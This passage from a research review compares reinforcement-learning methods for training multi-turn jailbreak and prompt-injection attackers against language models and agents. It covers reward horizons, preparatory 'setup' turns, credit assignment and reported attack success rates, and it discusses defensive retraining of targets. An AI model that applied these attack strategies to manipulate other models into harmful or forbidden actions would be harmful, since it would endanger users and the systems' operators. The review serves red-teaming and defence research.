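In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with the successor to SEMA. The new attacker reads each reply and decides whether to continue or stop. Within one or two updates under plain GRPO, it either always stopped after one message or always used every turn. Bonuses for correct decisions didn't fix this, because the attacker can't earn a bonus for an option it no longer chooses.

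Their solution was to teach the decision by example, first in a round of imitation and then alongside reinforcement learning. At each turn the judge's score for the latest reply determines the correct decision, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}}$$

where the second term is the error in predicting that decision and $\alpha$ is its weight. Depending on the weight, accuracy at recognizing success rose from 0.597 to as much as 0.921, where 0.5 is chance. A format marker and a decision to stop both have a right answer at each turn, whereas GRPO only gives a relative score to the conversation as a whole.

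### Whether pruning discards slow setups

Removing branches midway is risky when the test for removal considers only the current message, because a good setup turn can look just like a wasted one. DialTree's topic filter, however, doesn't require every message to pursue the goal directly. A classifier estimates the probabilities that the attacker's message follows from the goal, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The program drops the message only if the probabilities of "follows" and "neutral" add up to less than 0.9. A question about price matching would probably survive because it is neutral towards the goal of getting a discount. The filter might drop a setup message that denies the goal, such as one telling the shop's chatbot that price doesn't matter, even if the attacker planned to return to the subject later.

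The cap keeps branches at random, so it doesn't favor quick results either. Suppose 4 of the 64 branches at the third turn contain good setups that score nothing yet, and at least 32 others have scored a little. Keeping the 32 highest-scoring branches would remove all four setups. A random choice keeps two of them on average and loses all four only about 6% of the time. However, it is as likely to discard a promising branch as a poor one.

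The rule for ending a branch may discourage preparation more than either of these. A branch stops at its first success, and a target with one billion parameters is likely to fail early, so the attacker has little incentive to learn slow approaches. In tests on ten targets, the attacker sent an average of 2.79 messages per goal. Feng and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect in SEMA-Auto. The attacker learned to use 2.47 turns on average when a reply had to score 0.95 to count as a success, but only 1.02 when the threshold was 0.7. The final reward was nearly the same in both cases.

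Another option is to judge a branch by what it leads to. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which deals with conversations that include images, uses Monte Carlo tree search for this. The program picks a promising or little-explored branch, adds a turn and then plays up to $k$ further turns. The branch's value is

$$z = \frac{s_{t+k} - 1}{4}$$

where $s_{t+k}$ is the judge's score, from 1 to 5, for the last reply of the trial. The program passes this value back to the earlier turns on the path and uses it to decide where to search next. With $k = 0$ the preparatory question to the shop's chatbot looks worthless, but with $k = 1$ the program can see the discount it leads to. Preparation that takes longer than $k$ turns to pay off still goes unnoticed.

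### Planning in words

GALA, introduced in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), plans one message at a time and never changes the attacker's weights. It is built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. After each reply, the attacker updates written notes on the conversation's progress, what it has learned, what is still missing, which approaches it has tried and how the target responded. It then chooses an approach and writes its reasons and the next message. In the shop example, the notes would list the pricing policy as known and the discount as missing, so a preparatory turn can count as progress before it produces a failure.

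GALA also learns from its past conversations. After a success, it records any new approach and the kinds of goal that approach suits. After a failure, it writes a critique of its own wording to use in its next attempt at the same goal. With up to five turns and one retry, it succeeded on 91% of 100 goals against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 87% against Llama-3.1-8B and 92% against Llama-3.1-70B. GOAT, a similar planner with a fixed list of approaches, reached 80% to 86%.

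The learning accounts for only a small part of this. Against Llama-3.1-8B, GALA succeeded on 80% of goals without learning, 83% with either kind alone and 87% with both. Each percentage point is one goal, so the three-point gains could easily be chance. The underlying model matters much more. Success fell to 51% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the attacker, partly because the planner relies on its own notes, and the weaker model misread the target's replies and underestimated its own progress.

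SEMA-Auto reacts to replies, while SEMA plans every turn in advance. They share a reward and a training target, which allows a closer comparison of the two approaches. Across five targets on HarmBench, SEMA-Auto's average attack success rate was 82.2% and SEMA's was 67.4% when only the last reply counted. When a successful attack at any turn counted, the rates were 88.8% and 83.8%. Counting the successes that SEMA later lost thus shrinks the gap by about two thirds, so much of the benefit of reading replies seems to come from stopping once an attack has succeeded.

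Planners can also retry a message or go back to an earlier turn. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rules for revising, retrying and going back. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets, although swapping the message writer changed success more than swapping the rules did. Repeatedly sampling from Crescendo's one general strategy eventually did about as well as working through X-Teaming's list of different strategies. For some of these methods, much of the success comes from the number of calls they make to the target.

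### Trial runs in a simulator

Developers can let an attacker test attacks on a copy of the target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for Atlas's browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user. While it is still reasoning, the attacker can send a candidate attack to a simulator, which runs the target on it and returns the target's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the candidate and retest it several times before choosing a final version.

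This combines planning with a learned policy, because the attacker is trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the goals are long-horizon and success is rare and comes late. However, the target takes most of the steps. The attacker plants one piece of text, and the target may then take tens or hundreds of steps, so there is no direct counterpart to a setup turn in conversation.

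According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports, and the company used the results to train a more resistant version of the agent. The post gives no success rates and no comparison with an attacker that couldn't run trials. In later work on GPT-Red, OpenAI trained the attacker and a range of defenders together. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained with GPT-Red, had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections.

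The simulator also shows the attacker the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to users. This gives internal testers an advantage, so an attack they find quickly could take an outsider much longer to discover.

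## Testing whether setup turns matter

Long horizons, turn-by-turn credit and search all make training more complicated. They are worth the trouble only if early turns change how conversations end.

Long-horizon training has an advantage only when the early turns that help later ones score poorly at the time. If the judge immediately gives a useful early turn a high score, short-horizon training can learn it too.

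### Removing a turn

He and colleagues ran the turn-removal test behind TRACE's credit assignment on both successful and failed conversations. A final reply counted as a success if the judge's score passed a threshold, which is 0.9 in their training setup. Each removal therefore had one of two results for a successful conversation and one of two for a failed one:

| Original conversation | After the removal | Share of turns |
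|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 47.1% |
| Success | Success | 52.9% |
| Failure | Failure | 94.1% |
| Failure | Success | 5.9% |

By this measure, nearly half of the earlier turns in successful conversations were necessary, and the rest could be removed without changing the result. In failed conversations, almost no single turn caused the failure.

He and colleagues later ran the procedure on a larger set of 4,464 successful conversations and found 2,528 necessary turns. At 2,248 of these (89%), the target didn't refuse, and a safety classifier rated its reply harmless. A judge that scores only harm would have given these turns little or no reward. This is the most direct evidence that useful early turns score poorly at the time, although a judge that also rewards relevance and detail might have given some of them credit.

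By the same numbers, at least 1,936 of the 4,464 successful conversations (43%) had no necessary turn, and the count is higher if any conversation had more than one. Some of these may have succeeded with the first message, so they had no earlier turn to remove.

### How far to trust the 47.1%

Each removal produces only one new reply. The result may be unreliable even though repeating the test would give nearly the same reply, because a small change to the history can alter the reply for reasons unrelated to preparation. A drop in score from 0.92 to 0.88 is enough to turn a success into a failure.

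Let $n$ be the true share of necessary turns, and let $f$ be the chance that removing an unnecessary turn spoils the success anyway. If removing a necessary turn always spoils it, then

$$\text{measured share} = n + (1-n)f$$

A measured share of 47.1% implies a true share of about 41% if $f = 10\%$, but only about 24% if $f = 30\%$. $f$ is hard to estimate from the failed conversations. Removals rarely turned a failure into a success, but a failed conversation can end far below the threshold, while a successful one stops as soon as a reply passes it, sometimes only barely. Rewording a turn without changing its content and then rerunning the final reply would give a better estimate.

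Removing one turn at a time understates the value of two redundant turns, because each looks useless while the other is still there. It can also overstate the value of turns that depend on each other. If each of three questions refers to the answer before it, removing any one can confuse the target, so all three look necessary even if one well-written question could have replaced them.

The 47.1% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much preparation contributes. Removing all the earlier turns at once would test this better. The procedure already does so in two-turn conversations, but in longer ones the final message may make no sense on its own. For example, "Apply that to my kettle" can't get a discount from a chatbot if the turns explaining what "that" refers to have been removed.

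Another test is to rewrite the whole conversation as a single message. He et al. mention a 2025 analysis, M2S, which found that this often works as well as the original conversation. The single message still contains the preparation, so M2S is evidence against the need for separate turns, but not against the need for context. An attacker that can write long messages may be able to set up and exploit a weakness in one turn, in which case even myopic training would reward the setup.

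In a failed conversation, the removal procedure can identify a turn that prevented success only if the remaining turns would succeed without it. A good setup turn that the attacker later failed to build on therefore looks the same as a pointless one, so the 94.1% for failed conversations doesn't mean that their early turns were worthless.

### Inserting a turn

Xiong and colleagues did the reverse. They inserted an extra message at the beginning or in the middle of existing conversations, kept the attacker's other messages the same, and measured how harmful the final reply was. They sorted the inserted messages into six levels by how harmful the target's direct reply to each one was, with the sixth level for messages that the target refused.

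As the level rose, the final reply at first became more harmful on average than in the unchanged conversations, then much less harmful. So a moderately harmful reply earlier in the conversation made later harm more likely, and a refusal made it less likely.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of successful and failed conversations, because the attacker's other messages were identical. Extra length can't explain the improvement, because every insertion added one turn and the insertions with the least harmful replies did no better than the unchanged conversations.

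Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to messages that are too openly harmful. But they assigned messages to the sixth level because the target refused them, so that level would also include any harmless message the target refused by mistake. The test shows most clearly that a refusal affects later replies. It may exaggerate the damage, because the attacker's later messages were fixed and couldn't adapt to the refusal.

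These results support long-horizon training less than they seem to. The insertions that helped had already earned a moderate immediate score, and refusals would earn almost nothing. Myopic training would therefore tend to learn such insertions and avoid refusals without looking ahead. It would go wrong only if replies with even higher immediate scores reduced the chance of later success.

Removal and insertion tests seem to give conflicting results about harmless turns. Most of the turns that He and colleagues found necessary had harmless replies, yet when Xiong and colleagues inserted a message with a harmless reply, it didn't help. This is probably because Xiong and colleagues varied how harmful the inserted messages were, not how well they prepared for what came next. The removed turns, in contrast, had been written by an attacker for the conversations they were in. Most harmless questions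 to the shop's chatbot don't help an attacker get a discount, but a question about price matching can.

### Differences between stages and targets

He and colleagues also compared the attacker's messages at each stage of successful and failed conversations. Successful conversations usually began with messages that a classifier rated safe and became more explicit later. Failed ones more often departed from this pattern, in either direction. The team concludes that a message's effect depends on the stage at which the target receives it.

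The comparison alone can't establish this, because a difficult goal could lead to both unusual messages and failure. The pattern also reflects how the attackers had learned to write. The insertion results support the conclusion for refusals, but Xiong and colleagues did not place the same message at every stage of a conversation.

The classifier rated the opening message safe in 87% of successful conversations against gpt-oss-20b, 78% of those against Qwen2.5-7B and 56% of those against Llama-3.1-8B.

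Llama-3.1-8B wasn't necessarily vulnerable mainly to quick attacks. When Xiong and colleagues raised the turn limit, success against Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B levelled off after about four turns, while success against Llama kept rising more gradually. Some of that rise may come from extra chances to succeed rather than from preparation in earlier turns. Neither the typical opening message nor the number of useful turns is enough to predict how much a target's earlier replies affect its later ones.

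What an attacker learns also depends on the target it trains against. An attacker trained with TRACE against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on an average of 90.9% of goals against that model, but only 42.1% against gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B. One trained against gpt-oss-20b transferred better, averaging 80.1% against its own target and 72.0% against the other two models. Part of the first attacker's drop comes from TRACE's deduction for refusals. Without that deduction, it succeeded on 66.2% of goals against gpt-oss-20b instead of 41.4%. Showing that setup turns matter for one target is therefore only weak evidence that they matter for another, particularly if the attacker learned to exploit the first target's refusals.

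### Separating preparation from extra chances

Researchers can also train or test attackers with one turn and with several. To separate the benefit of preparation from that of extra chances, one can compare a conversation of $k$ turns with $k$ separate one-message attempts. If a single message succeeds on goal $g$ with probability $p_g$, and a conversation of up to $k$ turns succeeds with probability $S_g(k)$, the difference is

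$$S_g(k) - \left[1-(1-p_g)^k\right]$$

Suppose the shop's chatbot grants 20% of direct requests for a discount. At least one of three separate requests then succeeds 48.8% of the time. A three-turn conversation that succeeds 50% of the time has therefore gained almost nothing from its history, whereas an 80% success rate would be a large gain. The conversation can also do worse than separate requests if an early refusal makes the chatbot more cautious.

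He and colleagues mention a second 2025 analysis, which found that when a multi-turn attack relies on direct requests, its advantage is often close to the gain from resampling single messages.

### Training with one turn or three

*David vs. Goliath* (February 2026) compared the two settings in training. Its attacker has no tools and talks to an AI agent with access to systems such as email and bank accounts. The attacker succeeds if it gets the agent to take a forbidden action. A program checks whether the action took place, so the success count doesn't depend on a language model grading the replies.

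The peaks mentioned earlier, 73.1% with one attacker message and 77.4% with up to three, come from 41 held-out tasks. The attacker settled on short, direct messages in both settings, and the researchers found no complex planning across turns. They had expected it to develop elaborate social manipulation.

The 4.3-point gap amounts to less than two tasks, and it compares the highest points of two training curves, which can be high partly by luck. The gap could also come from the extra chances that two additional turns give the attacker. In the final test, the trained attacker succeeded on 67.0% of single attempts, and on an estimated 80.4% of tasks when it had ten separate attempts at each. A rise of about four points is well within that 13.4-point difference.

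But the experiment gave preparation little opportunity to help:

- The three-turn attacker could write at most 64 tokens per message, while the one-turn attacker could write 1,024. The one-turn attacker used only about 70, so its larger allowance mattered little, but the 64-token limit may have made preparation harder.
- The test included only tasks on which the untrained attacker had succeeded at least once in 100 attempts (and at most 6% of the time). This ensured that the tasks were possible, but it left out those the untrained attacker never solved, which may be the ones that require planning.
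- Half of the training conversations were with a version of the agent that had no special instructions to be vigilant about security. Direct messages were therefore more likely to earn a reward early in training.

The comparison also used a target, Qwen2.5-32B, against which one message was often enough. Against other models, the one-message attacker's success rate was 57.8% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% for GPT-5 Nano and zero for Claude 3 Haiku. The last three would have been more informative targets for comparing one turn with three, because a single message rarely worked on them. The experiment shows that planning was unnecessary against one fairly vulnerable target, but not whether it would help against a more resistant one.

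### A larger gain in MultiBreak

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single messages, and that this advantage grew with the number of turns. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. For comparison, they used another attack generator, ADV-LLM, to write single messages for the same goals. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, the gain from six turns reached 44.8%.

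The models that wrote these conversations learned by imitating successful examples, whereas the attacker in *David vs. Goliath* learned by reinforcement learning. The models also wrote every message in advance, as SEMA does. The gain is therefore weak evidence about which reward horizon works better in training. It could still show that accumulated context makes targets more vulnerable, but the size of the effect is uncertain because of how the team selected the conversations.

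The benchmark kept a conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its trials across several targets and judges. The description of the comparison includes no such filter for the single messages. Suppose one generator writes 100 conversations for the shop's chatbot and another writes 100 single messages, and 30 of each always work while the rest never do. If a tester keeps only the conversations that work but keeps all the single messages, the conversations score 100% and the single messages 30%, even though the generators are equally good. Some targets in the final tests weren't used for filtering, which weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The comparison also used only goals for which a conversation had already worked, which puts single messages at a further disadvantage.

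The 44.8% figure may also overstate the gain, because the categories with the lowest single-message scores are likely to include some that scored low by chance, and those would tend to improve in any second measurement. A fairer comparison would use one set of single messages to choose the categories and another to measure the gain.

A smaller experiment avoids the filter. Song and colleagues took 50 new goals and had their trained generators write conversations without selecting the successful ones. The table gives the success rates in percent:

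| Target | Original single request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

Conversations of two to six turns did better than single requests against all three targets, but the gain ranged from 2.8 to 12.8 points. Going beyond six turns added one or two points against two targets and lost six against the Llama model. The generators had trained mainly on conversations of two to six turns, so their longer ones may simply have been worse.

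Even these gains don't isolate the effect of preparation, because the conversations differed from the single requests in wording as well as in number of turns. The single requests came unchanged from an existing dataset, while models trained to attack wrote the conversations. The test also used only 50 goals, so a success rate of 8% means four successes.

The result may also depend on the judge. On the full benchmark, the success rate against the DeepSeek model was 83.3% with one judge and 26.6% with another. A disagreement that large could easily hide or create a difference of a few points between short and long conversations.

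### Repairing the target

If attacks depend on setup turns, training the target to handle those turns more carefully might make it safer. He et al. tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using the 4,464 successful conversations described above. They rewrote the target's replies at two kinds of turn. At the necessary turns with harmless replies, the new replies still helped the user but warned of possible misuse and limited what the information was suitable for. At turns with harmful replies, including the last one, the new replies refused or offered a safe alternative.

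The team then trained the target with DPO to prefer the new replies to the old ones. They trained one version on both kinds of turn and another without the setup turns, and tested both against three multi-turn attacks. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Attack | No extra training | Without setup turns | With setup turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 47.17 | 17.61 | 15.72 |
| MUSE-A | 51.57 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
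| TRACE | 87.84 | 10.06 | 9.43 |
| Average | 62.19 | 9.64 | 9.01 |

He and colleagues report an average of 58.63 for the original model, but the three rates they list average 62.19. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the two trained versions.

Including setup turns in training lowered the average attack success rate by 0.63 percentage points. The rates are consistent with 159 test goals for each of the three attacks, which would mean about 46 successes in 477 conversations after training without setup turns and 43 after training with them. A difference of three successes could easily be chance, and the success rate rose slightly for one of the three attacks. Almost all of the improvement came from training on harmful replies.

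Leaving out the setup turns also removed 2,248 of about 7,000 training examples, so the comparison isn't quite equal. If more examples make the target safer, the version with setup turns had an advantage, yet it did only slightly better.

The setup turns may still have contributed substantially to the original attacks. Both versions learned to refuse the final harmful request with the earlier conversation in context, which can stop an attack even if it depends on its setup turns. If the shop's chatbot learns to refuse a discount even after describing its price-matching policy, the attack fails whether or not the chatbot also becomes more careful about describing the policy. One could measure the value of early intervention separately by training one version only on setup turns and another on the same number of final turns.

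Training on setup turns may have other benefits. The model trained on them answered 35.6% of questions correctly on GPQA, a difficult science test, compared with 32.0% for the one trained without them and 34.2% for the original model. He and colleagues suggest that distinguishing preparation from direct harm lets the target intervene without refusing too much. But GPQA tests scientific reasoning rather than willingness to answer harmless requests, and the gap between the two trained models is only about 16 questions if the test used all 448.

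## Comparing horizons under matched conditions

Measuring what a longer reward horizon adds requires training attackers that differ only in how their messages earn credit. Park and colleagues come closest. They trained versions of one four-billion-parameter attacker against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same goals, judge and settings, and changed only how much weight later turns get in each message's advantage. A different judge counted successes in the tests, so a version is less likely to come out ahead by exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

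### Removing credit for later turns

Setting α, the weight on later turns, to 0 makes training fully myopic. An attacker trained this way succeeded on 90.58% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B, given three five-turn conversations per goal, and averaged 73.11% on four targets it had not trained against. With α = 1, which weights later turns and the immediate reply equally, the attacker succeeded on 97.26% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B and averaged 78.94% on the other four targets.

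The average over unfamiliar targets hides two opposite results. The table gives each target's success rate in percent, averaged over three benchmarks. Dynamic weighting sets the weights from the scores in each group of conversations.

| Target | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Dynamic weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | 90.6 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
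| Mistral-7B | 94.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8 | 29.1 | 21.5 | 14.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B are about the same size as the training target. On these three, immediate credit averages 87.9% and equal future credit 98.1%. Gemma accounts for about three quarters of that gap, while Qwen2.5-7B leaves almost no room for improvement. On gpt-oss-20b, immediate credit does better, by 28.8% to 21.5%. The published gap of 5.8 points is what remains when one averages three gains and a loss:

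$$\frac{3 \times 10.2 - 7.3}{4} \approx 5.8$$

Chance differences between training runs are a concern here, as they were with DialTree. An unlucky run for the myopic attacker may have exaggerated the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Park and colleagues report six scores on Llama-3.1-8B for attackers that got some credit for later results, across two sets of comparisons and at least four separately trained attackers. All six are between 95.9% and 98.6%, compared with 90.6% for the myopic attacker. On Gemma, the corresponding scores are between 89.9% and 96.1%, compared with 72.6%.

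The size of the updates doesn't explain the gap either. Adding a future part makes the advantages larger, so α = 1 may make the attacker's updates larger as well as different. Dynamic weighting rescales its advantages to the same spread as the myopic version's, and it did about as well as α = 1 on every target except gpt-oss-20b.

The gain may not come from patience. Future credit rewards setup turns, but it also rewards succeeding early and keeping the target in a failing state. With dynamic weighting, the attacker's successes come, on average, before the end of the second turn. The attacker's instructions also describe how to develop a conversation over several turns, so even the myopic version has some guidance on preparing for later turns. The experiment measures what the reward adds to those instructions.

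### The reversal on gpt-oss-20b

Across the three benchmarks, which differ in size, the attacker succeeded against gpt-oss-20b on 153 of 543 goals with α = 0, 149 with α = 0.5, 95 with α = 1 and 66 with dynamic weighting. Immediate credit (α = 0) beat α = 1 on the two larger benchmarks and lost by a single goal on the smallest. The particular choice of goals in the benchmarks can't explain a total difference as large as 58 goals, but differences between training runs could, because there is only one attacker per version.

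Giving the future half weight worked as well as giving it no weight against gpt-oss-20b, and nearly as well as giving it full weight against the other targets. Results against gpt-oss-20b got worse only with heavier weights, and were worst under dynamic weighting, which can weight the future even more heavily in early turns.

One possible explanation is that future credit fits the attacker more closely to how Llama-3.1-8B reacts over a whole conversation, and that those reactions don't carry over to a model with different training. TRACE's refusal deduction, a myopic signal, also hurt transfer, so a close fit to one target can reduce transfer with either horizon.

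Future credit can work against gpt-oss-20b. When Park and colleagues trained directly against this model, α = 1 reached 88.0% and dynamic weighting 91.2%, and both averaged over 95% on the other four targets. Practising on gpt-oss-20b therefore mattered far more than any choice of α. However, they did not train a myopic attacker against it, which would be needed to test whether the reversal persists under direct training. The same runs also give reason to be cautious about small gaps, because changing only the learning-rate schedule raised the α = 1 attacker from 88.0% to 95.8%, more than the 6.7 points that separate α = 0 from α = 1 on Llama-3.1-8B.

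### How far ahead credit needs to reach

The good results with α = 0.5 suggest that an attacker can benefit from looking ahead without giving every later turn full weight. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) also supports this. It measures an attack's "effective horizon", which is how much of the conversation must be kept to recover the progress made so far. On average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough, both for attacks found by search and for trained attackers.

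The same work then used this measure in training, and giving less outcome credit to messages from before the effective horizon produced better attackers. When targets were trained to resist attacks, rewards that reached only a few turns back worked nearly as well as rewards that covered the whole remaining conversation. Both results fit the earlier point about noise in credit assignment.

*PsychJail* (2026) favors early success by weighting the reward for a success at turn $t$ by $1/t$. Removing this weighting, while keeping the attacker's starting point, target, judge and training budget the same, lowered the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B by 2.64 points and made attacks succeed later. A long-horizon attacker can therefore benefit from some preference for early success, at least against an easy target. Removing the small per-turn reward for correctly formatted output had a larger effect,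 lowering the success rate by 8.64 points.

### One score for all turns or one for each

Park and colleagues also compared their turn-level credit with a method that gives every message the attacker sends the same advantage, based on the score of the last reply. Both methods credit messages for later results, but only turn-level credit distinguishes between the turns.

With three conversations per goal, dividing credit made no clear difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, last-turn credit reached 97.24%, the α = 1 version 98.57% and dynamic weighting 96.84%. Their averages on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were 95.47%, 96.67% and 96.64%. Dynamic weighting was slightly behind α = 1 on Llama-3.1-8B here but slightly ahead in the comparison of α values, so gaps of one or two points are too small to interpret.

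A single conversation per goal gives a clearer picture, because a less reliable attacker can't make up for a failure by trying again:

| Target | Last-turn credit | α = 1 | Dynamic weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | 84.1 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 92.8 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.6 | 75.3 | 81.7 |

Dynamic weighting beats last-turn credit by 3.8 points on the training target and by an average of 4.4 points on the other targets. The lead on the other targets is again due to Gemma, without which dynamic weighting would be 0.4 points behind. These figures are averages over five rounds of testing, which reduces the noise from the attacker's random choice of words but not the noise from training.

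The two training methods also differ in more than how they divide credit. Last-turn training uses one score per conversation, while turn-level training uses five. The tests count a success at any turn, so a conversation that succeeds at the third turn but ends in a refusal counts as a success, even though last-turn training would have given it a low score. Giving every message the sum of all five scores would isolate the effect of dividing credit. Park and colleagues analyse that method mathematically but don't include it in this experiment.

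Last-turn credit is cruder than the precise but immediate credit used in myopic training, yet it scored higher. With three conversations per goal, it scored 97.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 90.6% for myopic training. On the three similar targets, the scores were 95.5% and 87.9%. For this attacker, training beyond the immediate turn mattered more than assigning credit to the right turn.

### From an untrained attacker to TRACE

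He and colleagues began with an untrained three-billion-parameter attacker and added the parts of their method in steps. They tested each attacker on the target it had trained against, with one conversation of up to five turns per goal. The success rates, in percent, are again averages over three benchmarks:

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
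| No training | 43.0 | 23.2 | 20.8 | 29.01 |
| One outcome score for all turns | 80.2 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 72.37 |
| Credit divided in successful conversations | 86.2 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 77.45 |
| Credit divided in failed ones too | 87.8 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 81.58 |
| Refusal deduction added | 90.9 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 84.96 |

Training on the outcome added 43.4 points, and dividing the credit added another 9.2. The remaining 3.4 points come from the refusal deduction, which doesn't divide the credit. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker scored 87.8% without the deduction and between 83.6% and 90.8% with the different strengths the team tried. The full method uses the strength that scored best.

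Dividing credit among turns helped most against gpt-oss-20b, where it added 12.1 points, compared with 7.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. This makes sense if attacks rarely recover from an early refusal by gpt-oss-20b, because the attacker then has more to gain from learning which turn caused the refusal. Some of the gain comes from information the outcome-only attacker doesn't have, since TRACE's rule for failed conversations also draws on an earlier attacker's successes against the same target.

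He and colleagues computed the confidence intervals for their main comparison by resampling the test goals while keeping the trained attackers fixed, so the intervals don't include differences between training runs. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. On the same three benchmarks, the full TRACE attacker for Llama-3.1-8B averages 82.6% in the table above but 78.4% in a later test of transfer between targets. This 4.2-point difference is about as large as any one step after outcome training.

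### How much each part contributes

He and colleagues did not test a myopic attacker, so their 43.4-point difference combines the effect of training with the effect of looking ahead. Park and colleagues did not test an untrained attacker, so their results don't show how much training itself contributes. Bullwinkel and colleagues used per-turn rewards that gave no credit for later replies, and these raised success on HarmBench by 31 to 47.5 points. Myopic training can evidently produce gains of similar size to those from outcome training. Most of the difference between an untrained attacker and a strong one therefore probably comes from training on scores at all, whatever the horizon.

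Long-horizon training raised the attack success rate by about 7 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 10 on similar targets, but lowered it by 7 on gpt-oss-20b. In these results the attacker had three conversations per goal, which pushes good attackers towards 100% and shrinks the differences between them. The gap between last-turn and turn-level credit widened when the attacker had only one conversation, and the gap between myopic and long-horizon training might do the same. There are no published one-conversation results for α = 0 to check this.

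The evidence on dividing credit is less consistent. In one set of experiments, dividing credit added about four points with a single conversation per goal and at most about one point with three. In TRACE, it added nine points. TRACE had more room to improve, because its outcome-only attacker started at 72.4%, while the last-turn attacker in the other experiments started at 84.1% or more on three of the four targets. Still, TRACE's gain is more believable than an average that depends on Gemma alone, because it was positive on all three of TRACE's targets.

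### Why results from different papers don't combine

A myopic score from one paper can't be reliably compared with a long-horizon score from another, because papers can report widely different scores for the same method. Xiong and colleagues report that Siren succeeded on 37.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B with three conversations per goal, and Park and colleagues copied that figure into their own table. But He and colleagues report 60.79% for Siren with only one conversation per goal.

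Giving the same attacker more conversations can't lower its success rate, so the two results must come from different conditions. Both teams counted successes with the HarmBench classifier. He and colleagues used only 159 of the benchmark's 200 standard goals, but even if Siren had failed on the other 41, its success rate over the full set would have been 48%. He and colleagues tested Siren's published attacker, which is built on Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining difference may come from the version of the attacker or from how each team ran it.

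The apparent value of long-horizon training depends on which of these figures is used. An attacker trained only on the outcome beats Siren by an average of 34 points in Xiong and colleagues' tests, but by less than 8 in He and colleagues' tests. The results also differ on whether TROJail's process rewards help. The rewards helped in the original experiments, but in the later ones TROJail averaged 70.0% and outcome-only training 72.4%, though the two sets of experiments used partly different targets.

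Reported success rates for untrained methods vary just as much. ActorAttack, which plans its conversations with an existing model, succeeded on 59.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B with three conversations per goal in the TROJail experiments, and on 29.56% with one conversation per goal in the TRACE experiments. These figures are compatible, because at least one of three independent attempts with a 29.56% success rate would succeed about 65% of the time. But Feng and colleagues measured only 9.6% with one conversation per goal. They used replayed messages, as described earlier, and counted only the last reply.

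The same target model can also be easier to attack in one paper than in another. In the TRACE experiments, an untrained attacker succeeded on 42.1% of HarmBench goals against gpt-oss-20b with three conversations per goal. With the same benchmark and number of conversations, the four trained attackers in the comparison of α values succeeded on between 11.0% and 30.0%. He and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and a different setting could have made it much harder to attack. The reversal on gpt-oss-20b may therefore depend on the settings used to run the model.

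Differences in the attacker's base model and training target can pass for differences in method:

- Park and colleagues report an average of 98.26% for dynamic weighting and 86.58% for their reproduction of SEMA, but the two attackers started from different models. Built on the same Qwen2.5-3B model as the reproduction, dynamic weighting averages 89.1% and α = 1 averages 92.9%. The lead shrinks from more than 11 points to between 2.5 and 6.3.
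- He and colleagues set TRACE's 82.38% against gpt-oss-20b beside the 39.0% that Feng and colleagues reported for SEMA, and say themselves that the comparison is not fully controlled. TRACE had trained against gpt-oss-20b, while SEMA had trained against Llama-3.1-8B. A TRACE attacker that also trained against Llama-3.1-8B reached 49.9%, which cuts the lead from 43 points to 11.

### Small targets and five-turn conversations

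The comparisons of α and of turn-level credit, and TRACE's ablation, all use open models with 7 to about 20 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. The resulting attackers also work on larger models. The α = 1 attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded on about 98% of goals against both GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with three conversations per goal. A TRACE attacker trained against two targets reached 74.8% on GPT-4o and 77.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with one conversation. But neither team repeated its ablation on these models, so it is unknown whether looking ahead or dividing credit improved the results there. The α = 1 attacker's 98% success rate also leaves little room to measure any gain from a better training signal.

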